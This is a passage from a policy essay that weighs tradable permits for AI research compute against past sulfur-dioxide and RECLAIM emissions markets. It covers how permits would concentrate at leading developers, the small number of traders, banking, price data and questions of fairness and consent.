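| 15 percent for research, no trading | 1.5 | 22.5 | The purpose of every job |
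| 15 percent for research, with trading | 15 | 225 | The purpose of every job |
| 100 one-for-one permits, ceiling of 20 per run | 20 | 2,000 | Compute and the size of each run |

### Which way the permits would flow

Hot spots were rare under the sulfur program partly because the dirtiest plants could often cut emissions most cheaply, so trading tended to clean them up first. With compute, a developer that gives up a unit loses whatever that unit would have achieved, and this loss is probably largest for the developers with the best models.

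Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt that makes the argument precise. Progress in software is proportional to

*L*^0.55 × *K*^0.45,

where *L* is research labor, human or AI, and *K* is research compute. The value of one more unit of compute is then proportional to (*L*/*K*)^0.55. Suppose two developers have 50 units each and value progress equally, but AI assistance makes one developer's labor twice as productive. An extra unit is worth 46 percent more to that developer. It buys permits until *L*/*K* is the same at both, which happens at about 67 units against 33.

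The trade is then self-reinforcing, because more compute produces better models, which raise *L* again. By contrast, buying sulfur permits did not increase a power station's demand for them the next year. Tadepalli's estimates fit the first step of this feedback. METR attributed 80 percent of Anthropic's recent research speed-up to AI. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have had good reason to add research compute at the same time, and that accounting for this reduces AI's share to less than half.

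Compute still has diminishing returns in this model, so the leader would not buy every permit. Delaying the use of new models for research might also slow the flow of permits to the leader by narrowing its advantage in labor. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge such delays about as good as a cap on research compute, or slightly worse, and would ideally use both.

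Christoph's multipliers could bring back some of the sulfur program's luck. Suppose a security program costs $30 million whatever the size of the run and cuts a developer's multiplier from 3 to 1. It would free 200 permits on a run of 100 units, at $150,000 each, but only 20 on a run of 10 units, at $1.5 million each. The largest developers would adopt it first, for the same reason that scrubbers made most sense at the dirtiest plants. This depends on whether evaluators can tell real protection from paperwork.

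### A handful of traders

The sulfur program and RECLAIM each began with hundreds of sources, but only a few companies train the most advanced models. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project forecasts that even if its plan succeeded, only about ten companies would have at least a quarter of the leader's compute in 2035.

Laboratory markets that small have reached competitive prices, but their traders only wanted money. American utilities in the 1990s mostly served separate territories, so a utility that sold a permit seldom helped a competitor. An AI developer that sells one may help a rival take its customers, so it might refuse to sell, or buy permits just to keep others from using them. Developers might get much of the benefit of flexibility without a market, as utilities did when they shifted cuts among their own smokestacks. A developer with a fixed research allowance can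 move compute to its best projects without trading.

Trade between countries would be harder still. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China and argues that this advantage gives it more AI researchers and more experiments at once. Permits based on past use would lock in that ratio. Equal permits would force the United States to buy permits from China or leave chips idle. Montgomery's result that the starting division of permits doesn't affect the final one assumes that the parties trade, and two governments that fear each other's AI might not trade.

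### Saved permits and missing prices

Trading ratios for sulfur dioxide could stay fixed for years because the harm from an extra ton hardly changed. A compute permit, by contrast, allows more work the longer its owner holds it, because methods improve. If methods become twice as efficient every year, a permit for 10 units that a developer saves for two years allows as much work as 40 units would today. A developer could also save several years' permits for one very large run. The government could make permits expire, but that would risk a price spike like RECLAIM's. A ceiling on each run would make saving safer, but developers could still use saved permits for a burst of research.

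Regulators would also lack the cost data that zones and ratios require, though they may soon know what chips rent for. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*, reported that CME, an American futures exchange, planned contracts based on rental prices for two Nvidia AI chips, which would provide the first public reference price for compute. The contracts were still awaiting approval in late October, and the regulatory review was due to run until November 9, according to EconoTimes' *Hyperbolic CEO Proposes Market for Reselling Unused GPU Capacity* (2026).

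A regulator needs to know more than the rental price. If a chip rents for 3 dollars an hour and a developer would pay 10 to use it for research, a permit for that hour is worth up to 7 dollars. The regulator could learn the rental price from the futures market, but not what the developer would pay. Developers know that figure best, and they would have the same reason to exaggerate it that factories have to exaggerate their cleanup costs.

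### Exposure without neighbors

Environmental justice groups could identify the people who breathed a refinery's smoke, but the people exposed to a dangerous AI model may live anywhere. Mapping incomes around data centers therefore wouldn't show whether a trade had harmed the poor. If the danger is worldwide, a trade raises or lowers it for everyone. The inequality is that a few companies and countries receive most of the profit and control while everyone shares the risk.

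Who gets the permits matters more here than who trades them. Bornstein and Bedi would give them away in proportion to use, so the largest companies would receive the most. They argue this would keep companies from moving abroad and avoid forcing the large ones to drop users. Christoph would auction the permits and spend some of the money on auditors, evaluation centers and safety research in countries that lack them. That resembles California's payments to disadvantaged communities and has the same limit. An auditor in Jakarta doesn't make a training run in Texas safer without being able to inspect it. The AI Futures Project's plan would give countries that join a share of compute, which is closer to a share of control.

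Some harms from compute do depend on location. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that OpenAI's customers alone account for about 350 tons of carbon dioxide a day, and the power stations that emit it may also release soot and nitrogen oxides. If a company buys allowances and runs more chips in one data center, people near the power station that supplies it could breathe dirtier air. A local limit on the station's emissions, the familiar remedy, would work here too.

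The objection about residents' say becomes harder to answer with AI compute. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely 2026) quotes an October 2026 AP-NORC poll in which 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. A cap is one way for a government to act on that view, and Americans can at least vote on who sets it. People in most other countries can't, but a market among American developers would still expose them to its results.

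The moral objection to permits is also harder to answer for AI compute. Victims of pollution could in principle be compensated out of the savings from trading. If AI causes a catastrophe that kills most people, few would be left to pay or receive compensation. The buyer and seller would be trading a risk to people who never agreed to it, and even a perfectly accurate multiplier would not answer that objection.
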